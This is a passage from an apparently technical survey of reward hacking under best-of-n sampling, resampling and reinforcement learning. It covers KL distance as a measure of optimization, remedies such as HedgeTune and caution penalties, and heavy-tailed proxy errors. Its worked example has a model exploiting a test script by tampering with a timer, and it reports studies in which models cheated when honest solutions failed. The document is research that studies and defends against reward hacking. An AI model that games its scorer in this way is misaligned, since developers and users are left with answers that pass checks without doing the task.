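Best-of-n leaves the model's weights fixed, so any difference between the results at n = 1 and n = 1,000 comes from using the proxy to select from more answers.

The experiment also takes little compute. A researcher can draw one large pool of answers per prompt, score each answer once with the proxy and once with the stand-in for true reward, and then calculate what best-of-n would have returned at every smaller n. Gao and colleagues did this with an estimator that gives less noisy averages than repeatedly drawing small samples from the pool.

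### The chance of drawing an exploit

If a model produces an exploit with probability p on each draw, the chance that n independent draws contain at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that the pool contains an exploit reaches one half when n is about 0.69/p. In the programming example p is 0.001, and best-of-n returns an exploit whenever the pool contains one. It returns a wrong answer only if all n answers are wrong, which happens with probability 0.699^n. The true reward is the chance of returning a correct answer, which is therefore 0.999^n − 0.699^n.

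| n | Correct | Wrong | Exploit | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.301 |
| 4 | 0.757 | 0.239 | 0.004 | 0.762 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 1.019 |
| 693 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.000 | 0.632 | 1.126 |

True reward peaks at n = 16. Up to that point, extra draws mostly replace wrong answers with correct ones. At n = 16, only 0.3% of pools consist entirely of wrong answers, so further draws can barely raise true reward, but each still has a 0.1% chance of adding an exploit. True reward is above 0.90 for every n from 7 to 105 and falls below its starting value of 0.300 at n = 1,204.

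If the exploit were a hundred times rarer, best-of-n would need a hundred times as many draws, about 69,300, to return it half the time. Under the idealized training formula, the same change less than doubled the optimization needed. Training makes the exploit more common as it proceeds, whereas best-of-n samples from a frozen model, so the exploit is equally rare on every draw.

If the script capped scores at 1, random tie-breaking would pick the exploit in 0.33% of the pools that contain a passing answer, at any n. True reward would therefore level off near 0.997, as it does under training.

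### Measured curves that rise and fall

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found such a decline with a learned scorer. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to solve them. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution reaches the right final answer. At test time the first model wrote many solutions to each problem and the verifier chose one.

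With the 6-billion-parameter models, the share of problems solved rose as the number of sampled solutions increased to 400, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually turns up solutions that fool the verifier. They infer this from the shape of the curve, but the training procedure makes it plausible. The verifier learned from 100 solutions per training problem, so several hundred samples can include kinds of solution it rarely saw. Its training labels also counted any solution with the right final answer as correct, including some with flawed reasoning.

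Cobbe and colleagues also chose the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions. Voting among the top 3 to 5 worked best with 100 solutions, and voting among about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. Voting probably helps because a single solution that fools the verifier no longer determines the final answer on its own.

Another of their comparisons changes the sampling temperature as well as n. Their baseline was a single solution at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word. They sampled the verifier's candidates at temperature 0.7, which gives more varied solutions. The verifier's gain over the baseline therefore combines the effects of search and the change in temperature.

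Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the whole curve. With d again standing for the square root of the KL distance, the gold reward under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d (α − β d)

The derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak distance and therefore four times the KL distance. KL distance grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so reaching that point can take a very large increase in n. If the peak came at 2 nats, or n of about 19, the gain would reach zero at 8 nats, or n of about 8,100. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, and larger proxies had a smaller β.

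Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) and report that the formula predicted the results accurately. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data, because many formulas can fit the same stretch of a curve and then diverge beyond it.

The law describes averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave erratically. One question in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" at n = 10, a sentence about using something full of holes to stir liquid at n = 30, a description of a tornado at n = 100, and a description of a pothole at n = 30,000. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95, as it must when the pool grows. The gold score went from 0.48 to −0.15, −0.34 and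 0.55. The gold model thus rated the pothole above the sponge, although most people would consider the sponge the right answer.

### When more samples must do harm

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) formally define the decline in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their definition covers any selection method with a setting, such as n, that raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL distance from the reference policy. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if true reward falls beyond some value of that setting while expected proxy reward and KL distance continue to rise. They call this value the hacking threshold, and in their experiments true reward peaks there.

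By this definition, the programming example shows hacking from n = 17 onward. At n = 100 the true reward is still three times that of a single sample, so a user would be far better off with the "hacked" selection than with a single sample. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' standard, which compares true reward with its starting value, the example would count as hacking only from n = 1,204.

To determine when a decline must occur, Khalaf and colleagues rank the model's answers by proxy score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1, assuming that no two answers tie. Under best-of-n, the percentile of the returned answer has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1, the top of the ranking, as n grows. The effect on true reward therefore depends on how good the answers are at each percentile.

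Khalaf and colleagues conclude that true reward, plotted against n, has at most one turning point. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on the two ends of the ranking. Hacking occurs when true reward increases with proxy score among the lowest-ranked answers and decreases with it among the highest-ranked. A proxy that errs only in the middle of the ranking may therefore never cause a lasting decline. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also permits steady improvement.

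The theorem covers any bounded true reward, which appears to be too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles or between the 98th and 99.5th, and 0 otherwise. The true reward under best-of-n is then

0.8^n − 0.5^n + 0.995^n − 0.98^n

This peaks at 0.43 when n = 3, drops to 0.22 at n = 14, and peaks again at 0.47 near n = 92. Someone who tested n only up to 14 would conclude that 3 was the hacking threshold and miss the higher peak. Best-of-n always has a single peak if true reward rises and then falls just once along the ranking. The programming example meets this condition once ties are broken at random, because wrong answers fill the bottom 69.9% of the ranking, correct answers the next 30% and exploits the top 0.1%. More generally, if true reward is falling at the very top of the ranking, a large enough n will lower the average true reward of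 the selected sample.

Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the peak directly. The developer collects a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, and the algorithm finds the n at which the slope of true reward is zero:

∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. For the programming example the solution is 16.5, which matches the peak in the table. The developer needs true scores only once, perhaps from a judge too expensive to use on every answer.

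HedgeTune can account for an exploit only if the graded sample contains it. If a developer grades 300 answers from the example model, there is a 74% chance that none of them is an exploit. True reward would then appear to rise all the way up the ranking, and the algorithm would not limit n. HedgeTune is therefore better suited to errors that affect a few percent of answers than to very rare exploits.

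Khalaf and colleagues tested the algorithm on errors of the more common kind. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and altered the true reward so that it fell as the proxy score rose among the top-ranked answers. They then applied soft best-of-n, which picks randomly from n candidates but favors those with higher scores, and used the algorithm to tune how strongly it favors them. When they altered the top 5% of answers, this gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at n of about 50. They also trained proxies on labels from a separate gold model. If a proxy disagrees with the true reward throughout, the best setting is to pick at random, ignoring the proxy score.

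### Marking down unusual answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proposes a remedy, called caution, that doesn't need true scores. It trains a small network on ordinary answers sampled from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The network predicts well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for unusual ones, so its error measures how unusual an answer is for the reward model. At selection time, caution subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score.

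They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the predictor only on the model's answers to GSM8K training problems. They tested the method on GSM8K and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
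|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution reduced the fall in accuracy from about 8 points to 1.5. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with caution as improving consistently with n, but it still drops slightly from its peak. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's choices at n = 512 were almost always wrong. Picking the most typical answer without the reward model gave much better results, so using its scores made accuracy worse there.

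Caution also needed a large penalty weight to work. On GSM8K at n = 512, accuracy was 71.2% with no penalty, 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. At the higher weight, typicality strongly affects which answer is selected.

The method, a penalty on unusual answers, suits best-of-n because a large pool adds mostly rare answers. But the penalty also lowers the scores of correct answers that are unusual, and it lowers the score of an exploit very little if the exploit is common in the base model. It would offer no protection in Wahi's case, where the worthless output already makes up half of the base model's answers.

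### Pass-or-fail tests set a ceiling

In programming, many people instead sample answers one at a time until one passes a test suite. Because the search stops at the first pass, a higher-scoring exploit can't replace a correct answer that has already passed, so with extra attempts the share of tasks solved correctly can only rise or level off.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured where it levels off. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests miss some errors. They used these tests to choose which answers to accept, and much larger hidden test suites to check which answers were correct. An answer that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite was a false positive.

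With unlimited attempts, accuracy on a task equals the share of passing answers that are correct. If 80% of a model's passing answers are correct, resampling cannot raise its accuracy above 80%. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had higher false positive rates, with a nearly linear relationship across several model families. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

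These false positives look more like ordinary mistakes than hacks. Stroebl and colleagues examined ten of them and found logical errors, unhandled edge cases and slow code. For example, one function meant to keep only the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. The weak models therefore have higher rates because they make more errors that the tests miss, not because they try harder to cheat.

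Accuracy alone gives no reason to stop sampling, so Stroebl and colleagues penalized false positives. A correct answer scored 1, no answer scored 0, and the penalty for a false positive ranged from 0 to 8. They tried up to 200 attempts per task. The best number of attempts was often below 10, and with a penalty of 4 it was at most 5 for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the task.

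The results depend on the cost of a false positive and on the model. The false positive rate rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. The best number of attempts for those families was therefore much higher, particularly when the cost of a false positive was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

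It may seem odd that the false positive rate rises at all, since each draw is independent of the ones before. The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks leave the pool after one or two attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval:

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Correct per attempt | False positive per attempt | Rejected per attempt |
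|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58% | 87% | 3.25% | 9.75% |
| Hard | 42% | 13% | 21.75% | 65.25% |

The tests reject three quarters of the incorrect answers. The chance that the task is easy falls from 58% to 17% after one rejection and to 3% after two. On a hard task, an attempt is more likely to give a false positive than a correct answer, so it is worth making only if the penalty for a false positive is less than about 0.6 times the reward for a correct answer. With these numbers, the best limit is three attempts if the penalty is 0.7 times the reward, two if they are equal, and one if the penalty is twice the reward.

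### Longer reasoning and retries with feedback

People often use "more compute at test time" to cover several methods besides drawing more samples. Stroebl and colleagues separate methods that generate many candidates and choose one from methods that improve a single solution, such as step-by-step reasoning or revision after criticism. They add that people combine the two kinds and that the boundary between them is not always clear.

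Longer reasoning changes the distribution of a model's answers. In the programming example, a model with more time to think might write correct answers more than 30% of the time, and it might also find the exploit more than once in 1,000 attempts. No scorer chooses between candidates here, so a rise in hacking would mean that the exploit rate per answer had gone up. Increasing n cannot change that rate, so longer reasoning is closer to a change in capability than to a wider search.

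A model that retries with feedback sees the result of its last attempt before making the next. For example, a coding agent runs the tests, reads the error message and edits its program. The model's weights stay fixed, and the number of attempts can look like the n in best-of-n sampling, but the attempts are not independent, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for the chance of at least one exploit does not apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit, and each failure doubles the chance for the next attempt because the error messages reveal how the tests work. The chance of an exploit within eight attempts is then 23%, compared with 0.8% for eight independent attempts. Feedback can also make each attempt more likely to be correct, so retrying could either increase or reduce hacking, and best-of-n results are not enough to tell which.

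## Whether KL distance can put training and sampling on one scale

Researchers measure training in steps and best-of-n in samples, and there is no fixed conversion between the two. KL distance looks like a common unit because both methods replace the reference policy with a new one, and the distance between two policies does not depend on how they were produced.

In the programming example, KL distance puts training and sampling on one scale almost perfectly. Best-of-16 is 1.19 nats from the reference policy and returns a correct answer 98.1% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the idealized training path at the same distance. The comparison works less well for real models, because the usual formula for the KL distance of best-of-n has unstated assumptions, and real reinforcement learning moves much further from the reference policy than the idealized path does for the same gain.

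### The KL distance of best-of-n

As in the previous section, let u be an answer's percentile in the proxy ranking. Assume for now that no two answers tie and that no single answer has a noticeable probability. One draw is then equally likely to land at any percentile, so its density is 1 throughout. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is the derivative, n·u^(n−1).

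The KL distance is the average, under best-of-n, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

ln( n·u^(n−1) / 1 ) = ln n + (n − 1) ln u

Only ln u varies, and integration by parts gives its average:

∫ n u^(n−1) ln u du = [uⁿ ln u] − ∫ u^(n−1) du = −1/n

where u runs from 0 to 1 and the bracket is zero at both ends. Substituting this gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL distance is 0 at n = 1, 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats.

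The formula does not depend on the scores. A reward model that ranked answers in an arbitrary but fixed order would move the policy 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, just as a perfect one would. KL distance therefore measures how strongly the method selects, but not whether the selection improves the answers.

### When the formula overstates the distance

Gao and colleagues, like many others, treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is only an upper bound. The derivation treats every percentile as a different answer, but an answer with a 30% chance of appearing occupies a block of 30 percentiles. Best-of-n favors the top of that block over the bottom, and the formula counts this as KL distance even though the answer is the same.

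Their simplest case is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can move it at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula was also loose for a real model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, at n of about 20 on the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For best-of-100, the formula is therefore accurate to within 0.02 nats if no answer has a probability above one in a million.

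Tied scores have the same effect as likely answers. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the whole group behaves like a single answer. Beirami and colleagues assume that no ties occur, but Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extends the bound to scores that several answers can share. A reward model rarely gives two long answers exactly the same score, so the formula should be close there. A test suite gives the same score to every answer that passes, and the formula can then be far off. The programming example has only three distinct scores:

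| n | Formula (nats) | Actual distance (nats) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.757 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.19 | 0.981 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.43 | 0.905 |
| 693 | 5.54 | 3.36 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.15 | 0.368 |

However large n becomes, the actual distance can't exceed the 6.91 nats of a policy that always writes the exploit.

Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves based on the formula are conservative, because best-of-n achieved its proxy reward at a smaller distance than the curves show. For overoptimization, however, the same error makes best-of-n look better than it is. The formula puts best-of-16, with 98% correct answers, at 1.84 nats. On the idealized training path, the share of correct answers at 1.84 nats has fallen to about 80%. A plot based on the formula would therefore suggest that best-of-n resists overoptimization much better than training,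 although the two are nearly identical at equal actual distance.

### Reinforcement learning spent far more KL

Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n on the same proxies. They found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL to raise the gold reward, and also much more before the gold reward fell again.

Without a penalty, doubling the training steps roughly quadruples the KL distance, whereas doubling n in best-of-n sampling adds only 0.7 nats. If doubling the steps takes a training run from 10 nats to 40, best-of-n would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ samples to reach the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-n searching close to the initial policy, while each training step modifies the policy that the previous step produced. They calculated their best-of-n distances from the formula, so correcting them could only widen the difference.

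In theory, reinforcement learning and best-of-n would have almost the same curve if reinforcement learning found the exact KL-constrained optimum. Khalaf and colleagues analyse Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n that draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. They find that its KL distance is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same expected proxy reward. Mroueh proves that, for bounded rewards, the gap between best-of-n and the exact optimum shrinks exponentially as the KL distance grows.

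The extra KL therefore results from how people train in practice, because some of it comes from changes that don't affect reward. The amount wasted this way probably depends on the learning rate, batch size and other settings, so no constant factor converts nats of training into nats of sampling. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms.

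KL distance can still give an upper limit on a method's gain in proxy reward. Mroueh proves that if proxy scores under the reference policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy at distance K can gain more than σ√(2K). At 10 nats the limit is about 4.5σ, whether the policy came from training or sampling. A policy can fall short of the limit by any amount, and reinforcement learning usually falls further short than best-of-n.

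### Comparing methods by proxy score

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as an alternative to KL. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike than they had against KL.

Early on, reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n, so it needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward. Later, it peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n ever reached. A researcher comparing the two at a low proxy score would conclude that training hacks more, but could conclude the opposite at a high one.

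The programming example shows that two methods can match on both measures and still differ in how much they hack. Suppose a developer resamples until an answer scores at least 1. Beirami and colleagues call this "rewind-and-repeat" and show that its KL distance is exactly ln(1/w), where w is the chance that one draw passes. Here w is 0.301, so the distance is 1.20 nats.

| Method | KL distance (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Correct | Exploit |
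|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.19 | 1.000 | 98.1% | 1.6% |
| Resample until an answer passes | 1.20 | 1.001 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Best-of-16 returns nearly five times as many exploits because it selects for the speed bonus, while the other method accepts any pass. Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n has the better trade-off of the two between KL distance and win rate, the chance that a policy's answer outscores one from the reference policy. But they measure wins with the same score that best-of-n optimizes, so the comparison cannot show which method hacks less.

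The proxy score also depends on the scorer's scale, so it can't compare methods that used different scorers.

### Large proxy gains at almost no distance

Mroueh's limit depends on the tails of the proxy score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when the limit fails. It treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error and considers how often the error is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

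Their proof constructs a policy that usually behaves exactly like the reference but gives slightly more probability to answers with enormous errors. Choose a threshold t, and raise the frequency of answers whose error exceeds t to c/t. Each such answer contributes more than t, so together they raise the average proxy reward by at least about c. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(error > t) )

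As t increases, the factor c/t shrinks. The logarithm grows because the answers are rarer in the reference policy, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero.

This example compares two invented error distributions at c = 10. The chance of an error above t is 1/t³ in the first and e^(−t) in the second.

| Threshold t | Frequency of answers above t | KL cost, tail 1/t³ | KL cost, tail e^(−t) |
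|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 9.99 nats |

Every policy in the third column gains about 15 points of average proxy reward, and every policy in the fourth gains about 10. With the power law, a policy can achieve its gain with arbitrarily little KL by cheating less often and getting a higher proxy reward each time. With the exponential tail, the KL required stays near 10 nats.

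In the heavy-tailed case, the true reward barely changes, because a policy 0.02 nats from the reference gives almost the same answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches that of the reference policy as the KL distance goes to zero. Raising c still makes the proxy gain arbitrarily large. They call this large proxy gain with almost no change in true reward "catastrophic Goodhart". If error and true reward are instead independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without bound.

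Kwa and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that such policies exist, and that training may not find them. They think an ordinary penalized run would more likely increase both proxy reward and KL, so the true reward could still rise. They consider the bad outcome more likely when developers cap the KL distance or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. A bounded or light-tailed reward rules the problem out. The script in the programming example never awards more than 1.2 points, so no policy can gain more than 0.9 at any KL distance.

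The reward models they tested also looked light-tailed. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. They then used an automated search to find text with unusually high scores. Producing the best text they found in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. They did not search every possible text, so extreme scores may exist elsewhere. When they scored random strings of tokens instead, the evidence for light tails was ambiguous.

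The theory of Kwa and colleagues does not explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward should have prevented it, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in real reward models depend on the true reward. The independence assumption also matters in their theorem about light tails, and they give a counterexample in which a proxy that is right on average still leads to no improvement.

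Other scorers may have heavier tails than reward models. Kwa and colleagues mention trading profits, where clipping the reward would remove any incentive to consider very large gains and losses. An uncapped speed score could also be heavy-tailed if the model can tamper with the timer.

### Choosing block by block

The number of samples is also an unreliable measure, even among methods that only sample. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) introduced a version of best-of-n that selects blocks of tokens (words or parts of words) as the model writes. The model produces n candidates for the next block, a value function picks the best one by estimating the score of the finished answer, and the model continues from there. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL with about a tenth of the samples.

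Best-of-n on whole answers needs a single sample that is good throughout, whereas blockwise selection can assemble a good answer from good parts. Suppose an exploit has three steps, each with a 10% chance, so one answer in 1,000 contains the whole exploit. Best-of-n needs 693 answers to find it half the time. With one block per step, blockwise selection needs only 15 candidates per block for the same chance, since (1 − 0.9¹⁵)³ is about 0.5. But this requires a value function that scores the first step higher than the alternatives before the exploit has produced any reward.

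KL distance is a better guide than n in this example because the KL distances are much closer than the sample counts. They are about 2.8 nats for best-of-693 and 3.3 nats for the blockwise version, assuming that selection has no preference once a step has failed.

Beirami and colleagues bound the KL distance of the blockwise method by the best-of-n formula multiplied by the number of blocks, so comparisons at equal n may not be at equal KL. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers of up to 256 tokens on 1,024 prompts, using the lowest of several rewards as the result. Choosing among 4 candidates for each 16-token block scored higher than best-of-16 with whole answers. But 16 blocks at 0.64 nats each allow a distance of up to 10.2 nats, against 1.84 for best-of-16. Best-of-n with whole answers would need about 72,000 samples to reach 10.2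 nats under the formula. The blockwise method took less compute, but the experiment does not show that it gained more reward at equal KL.

When the reward is a sum over parts of the answer, exact KL-regularized optimization does not depend on block size. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that solving the problem part by part, with an adjusted penalty, gives the same reward and KL distance as solving it for the whole answer. Best-of-n lacks this property, so reports of n should also give the size of the unit selected.

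### Equal distance from two base models

All of these comparisons start from one reference policy. KL distance from two different base models is harder to interpret, because the models have different room to improve.

Three hypothetical base models write correct answers 10%, 30% and 90% of the time, and each writes the exploit 0.1% of the time. The scorer is the same as before. The table shows the share of answers that are exploits after optimization, under three ways of treating the models equally. The first two columns of results use the KL-penalized optimum, and the last uses best-of-n.

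| Correct answers at the start | Same KL distance (1.2 nats) | Same penalty (1/λ = 6.8) | Same n (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 24.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

At an equal KL of 1.2 nats, the best model cheats by far the most. A policy that always answers correctly is only 0.11 nats from this model, so almost all of the 1.2 nats can only go towards exploits, and its share of correct answers falls from 90% to 76%. The weakest model would need 2.3 nats to always answer correctly. At 1.2 nats it is still learning to solve the task and gets 74% of answers right.

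At an equal penalty the order reverses, because optimization multiplies the ratio of exploits to correct answers by about 3.9 in every model, and the best model starts with the lowest ratio. At equal n the three models are equally likely to draw an exploit, because that chance depends only on the exploit's frequency, which is the same in all three. Whether the more capable model hacks more, less or equally often therefore depends on what the experiment holds equal.

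*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a general reason for the dependence on the base model. It derives the largest possible gain in reward at each KL distance and proposes a way to estimate this curve using only samples from the base model. The base model and the scorer together determine the curve before any optimization, so 1.2 nats may be most of the useful range for one model and a small part of it for another.

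A small distance is also reassuring only if the reference policy is trustworthy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a base model that imitates a trusted policy, such as a careful human programmer. Good imitation keeps the KL distance from the trusted policy to the base model small, but it does not limit the distance from an optimized policy to the trusted one. If the programmer never writes the exploit and the base model writes it 0.1% of the time, a policy that writes it 1% of the time is only 0.014 nats from the base model but infinitely far from the programmer.

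### Comparisons that KL distance supports

KL distance is a sound measure of the amount of optimization when the reference policy and optimization method stay fixed. Checkpoints from a single training run meet this condition. Runs of the same algorithm with different KL penalties also meet it, which is how Gao and colleagues could tell that a penalty acted like early stopping. They also compared proxies of different sizes at equal KL. This comparison is fair because every run began from the same policy and used the same algorithm, so the KL distance at which true reward peaks reflects the quality of the proxy.

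KL distance can also be used to compare selection rules on one frozen model, such as best-of-n with soft best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson, if the researcher uses actual distances. When there are few distinct scores, the researcher can calculate the distances from the frequency of each score. For other cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference policy's probability of the selected answer. It followed the true distance closely in their numerical tests.

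The KL distances from training and sampling can be compared only if they are in the same unit. Some researchers report KL per answer and others per token, and 0.04 nats per token is about 10 nats over an answer of 256 tokens.

For agents that act over many steps, the choice of distributions to compare also matters. A slightly higher dose of insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of single actions but can gradually produce very different glucose levels. In experiments, *Correlated Proxies* found that penalizing changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there consistently prevented reward hacking better than penalizing changes in the distribution of actions. It also found that chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in probability and so penalizes rare behaviour more heavily, often did better than KL. In the power-law example above, the chi-squared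 divergence rises from about 10,000 to 1,000,000 as t goes from 100 to 10,000, while the KL distance falls from 1.06 to 0.02 nats.

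## Changing only the model

To isolate capability, a researcher changes the base model and keeps the scorer, training settings and number of samples fixed. The results are harder to interpret than those from comparing checkpoints or sample counts, because a new base model differs in several ways at once. It may solve the task more often, have learned more exploits, carry them out more reliably and respond differently to the same training settings. Most researchers reduce these differences by comparing several sizes from one model family.

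### Honest success and exploits both become likelier

In the programming example, each answer has a 0.001 probability of containing the exploit. Suppose this is because the model thinks of tampering with the timer in 10% of its answers, goes ahead in 10% of those cases, and writes working code in 10% of those attempts. A more capable model that always wrote working code would have an exploit rate of 0.01, even if it were no more inclined to cheat.

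At that rate, best-of-n returns an exploit half the time at n = 69 instead of n = 693. If the rate of correct answers stays at 30%, the best n falls from 16 to 10, and the highest achievable true reward falls from 0.981 to 0.880.

A more capable model should also write more correct answers. The table combines two rates of correct answers with two exploit rates. The last column assumes the script caps scores at 1, so exploits and correct answers tie.

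| Correct | Exploit | n at which half the pools contain an exploit | 1/λ at which exploits equal correct answers | Exploits among passing answers, scores capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 693 | 28.5 | 0.33% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 | 34.0 | 0.11% |
| 30% | 1% | 69 | 17.0 | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1% | 69 | 22.5 | 1.1% |

When the exploit earns a bonus, a higher rate of correct answers gives no protection under best-of-n, because a single exploit in the pool outscores all the correct answers. It gives some protection under training, where the point at which exploits overtake correct answers depends on the logarithm of the ratio between their rates. With capped scores, the outcome depends on the ratio itself.

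The model in the bottom row is better at both programming and cheating. It hacks more than the original model by all three measures, because its exploit rate is ten times as high and its rate of correct answers only three times as high. A success rate of 30% can rise by at most a factor of 3.3, but a rare exploit can become hundreds of times more common.

The reverse can happen on hard tasks, such as the earlier problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts and cheats on once in 1,000. If a better model solves it once in ten attempts and cheats as often as before, exploits fall from 91% to about 1% of passing answers when scores are capped.

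Several observations suggest that models turn to exploits when they can't succeed honestly. In the text-based games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models hacked more as the games became harder, a comparison that keeps the model fixed and changes only its chance of success. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 16,000 solutions to an arithmetic puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and noticed that it occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution. *SpecBench* (2026) also found that more capable released models tended to have a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though these models differ in much more than capability.

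### Larger networks trained from scratch

The best-known evidence that larger models hack more comes from Pan and colleagues, who varied their networks' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained networks of each size on them, and scored the results by the true reward.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell with size | Sharp transition |
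|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for health costs too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
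| Atari game | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Yes | No |

As network size increased, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain size.

The highway merge is an example of an abrupt fall. Simulated human drivers travel along a main road while an autonomous car approaches on a ramp. A network controls the autonomous car's acceleration, using the positions and speeds of that car and the cars nearby. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average velocity. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the cars behind slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp.

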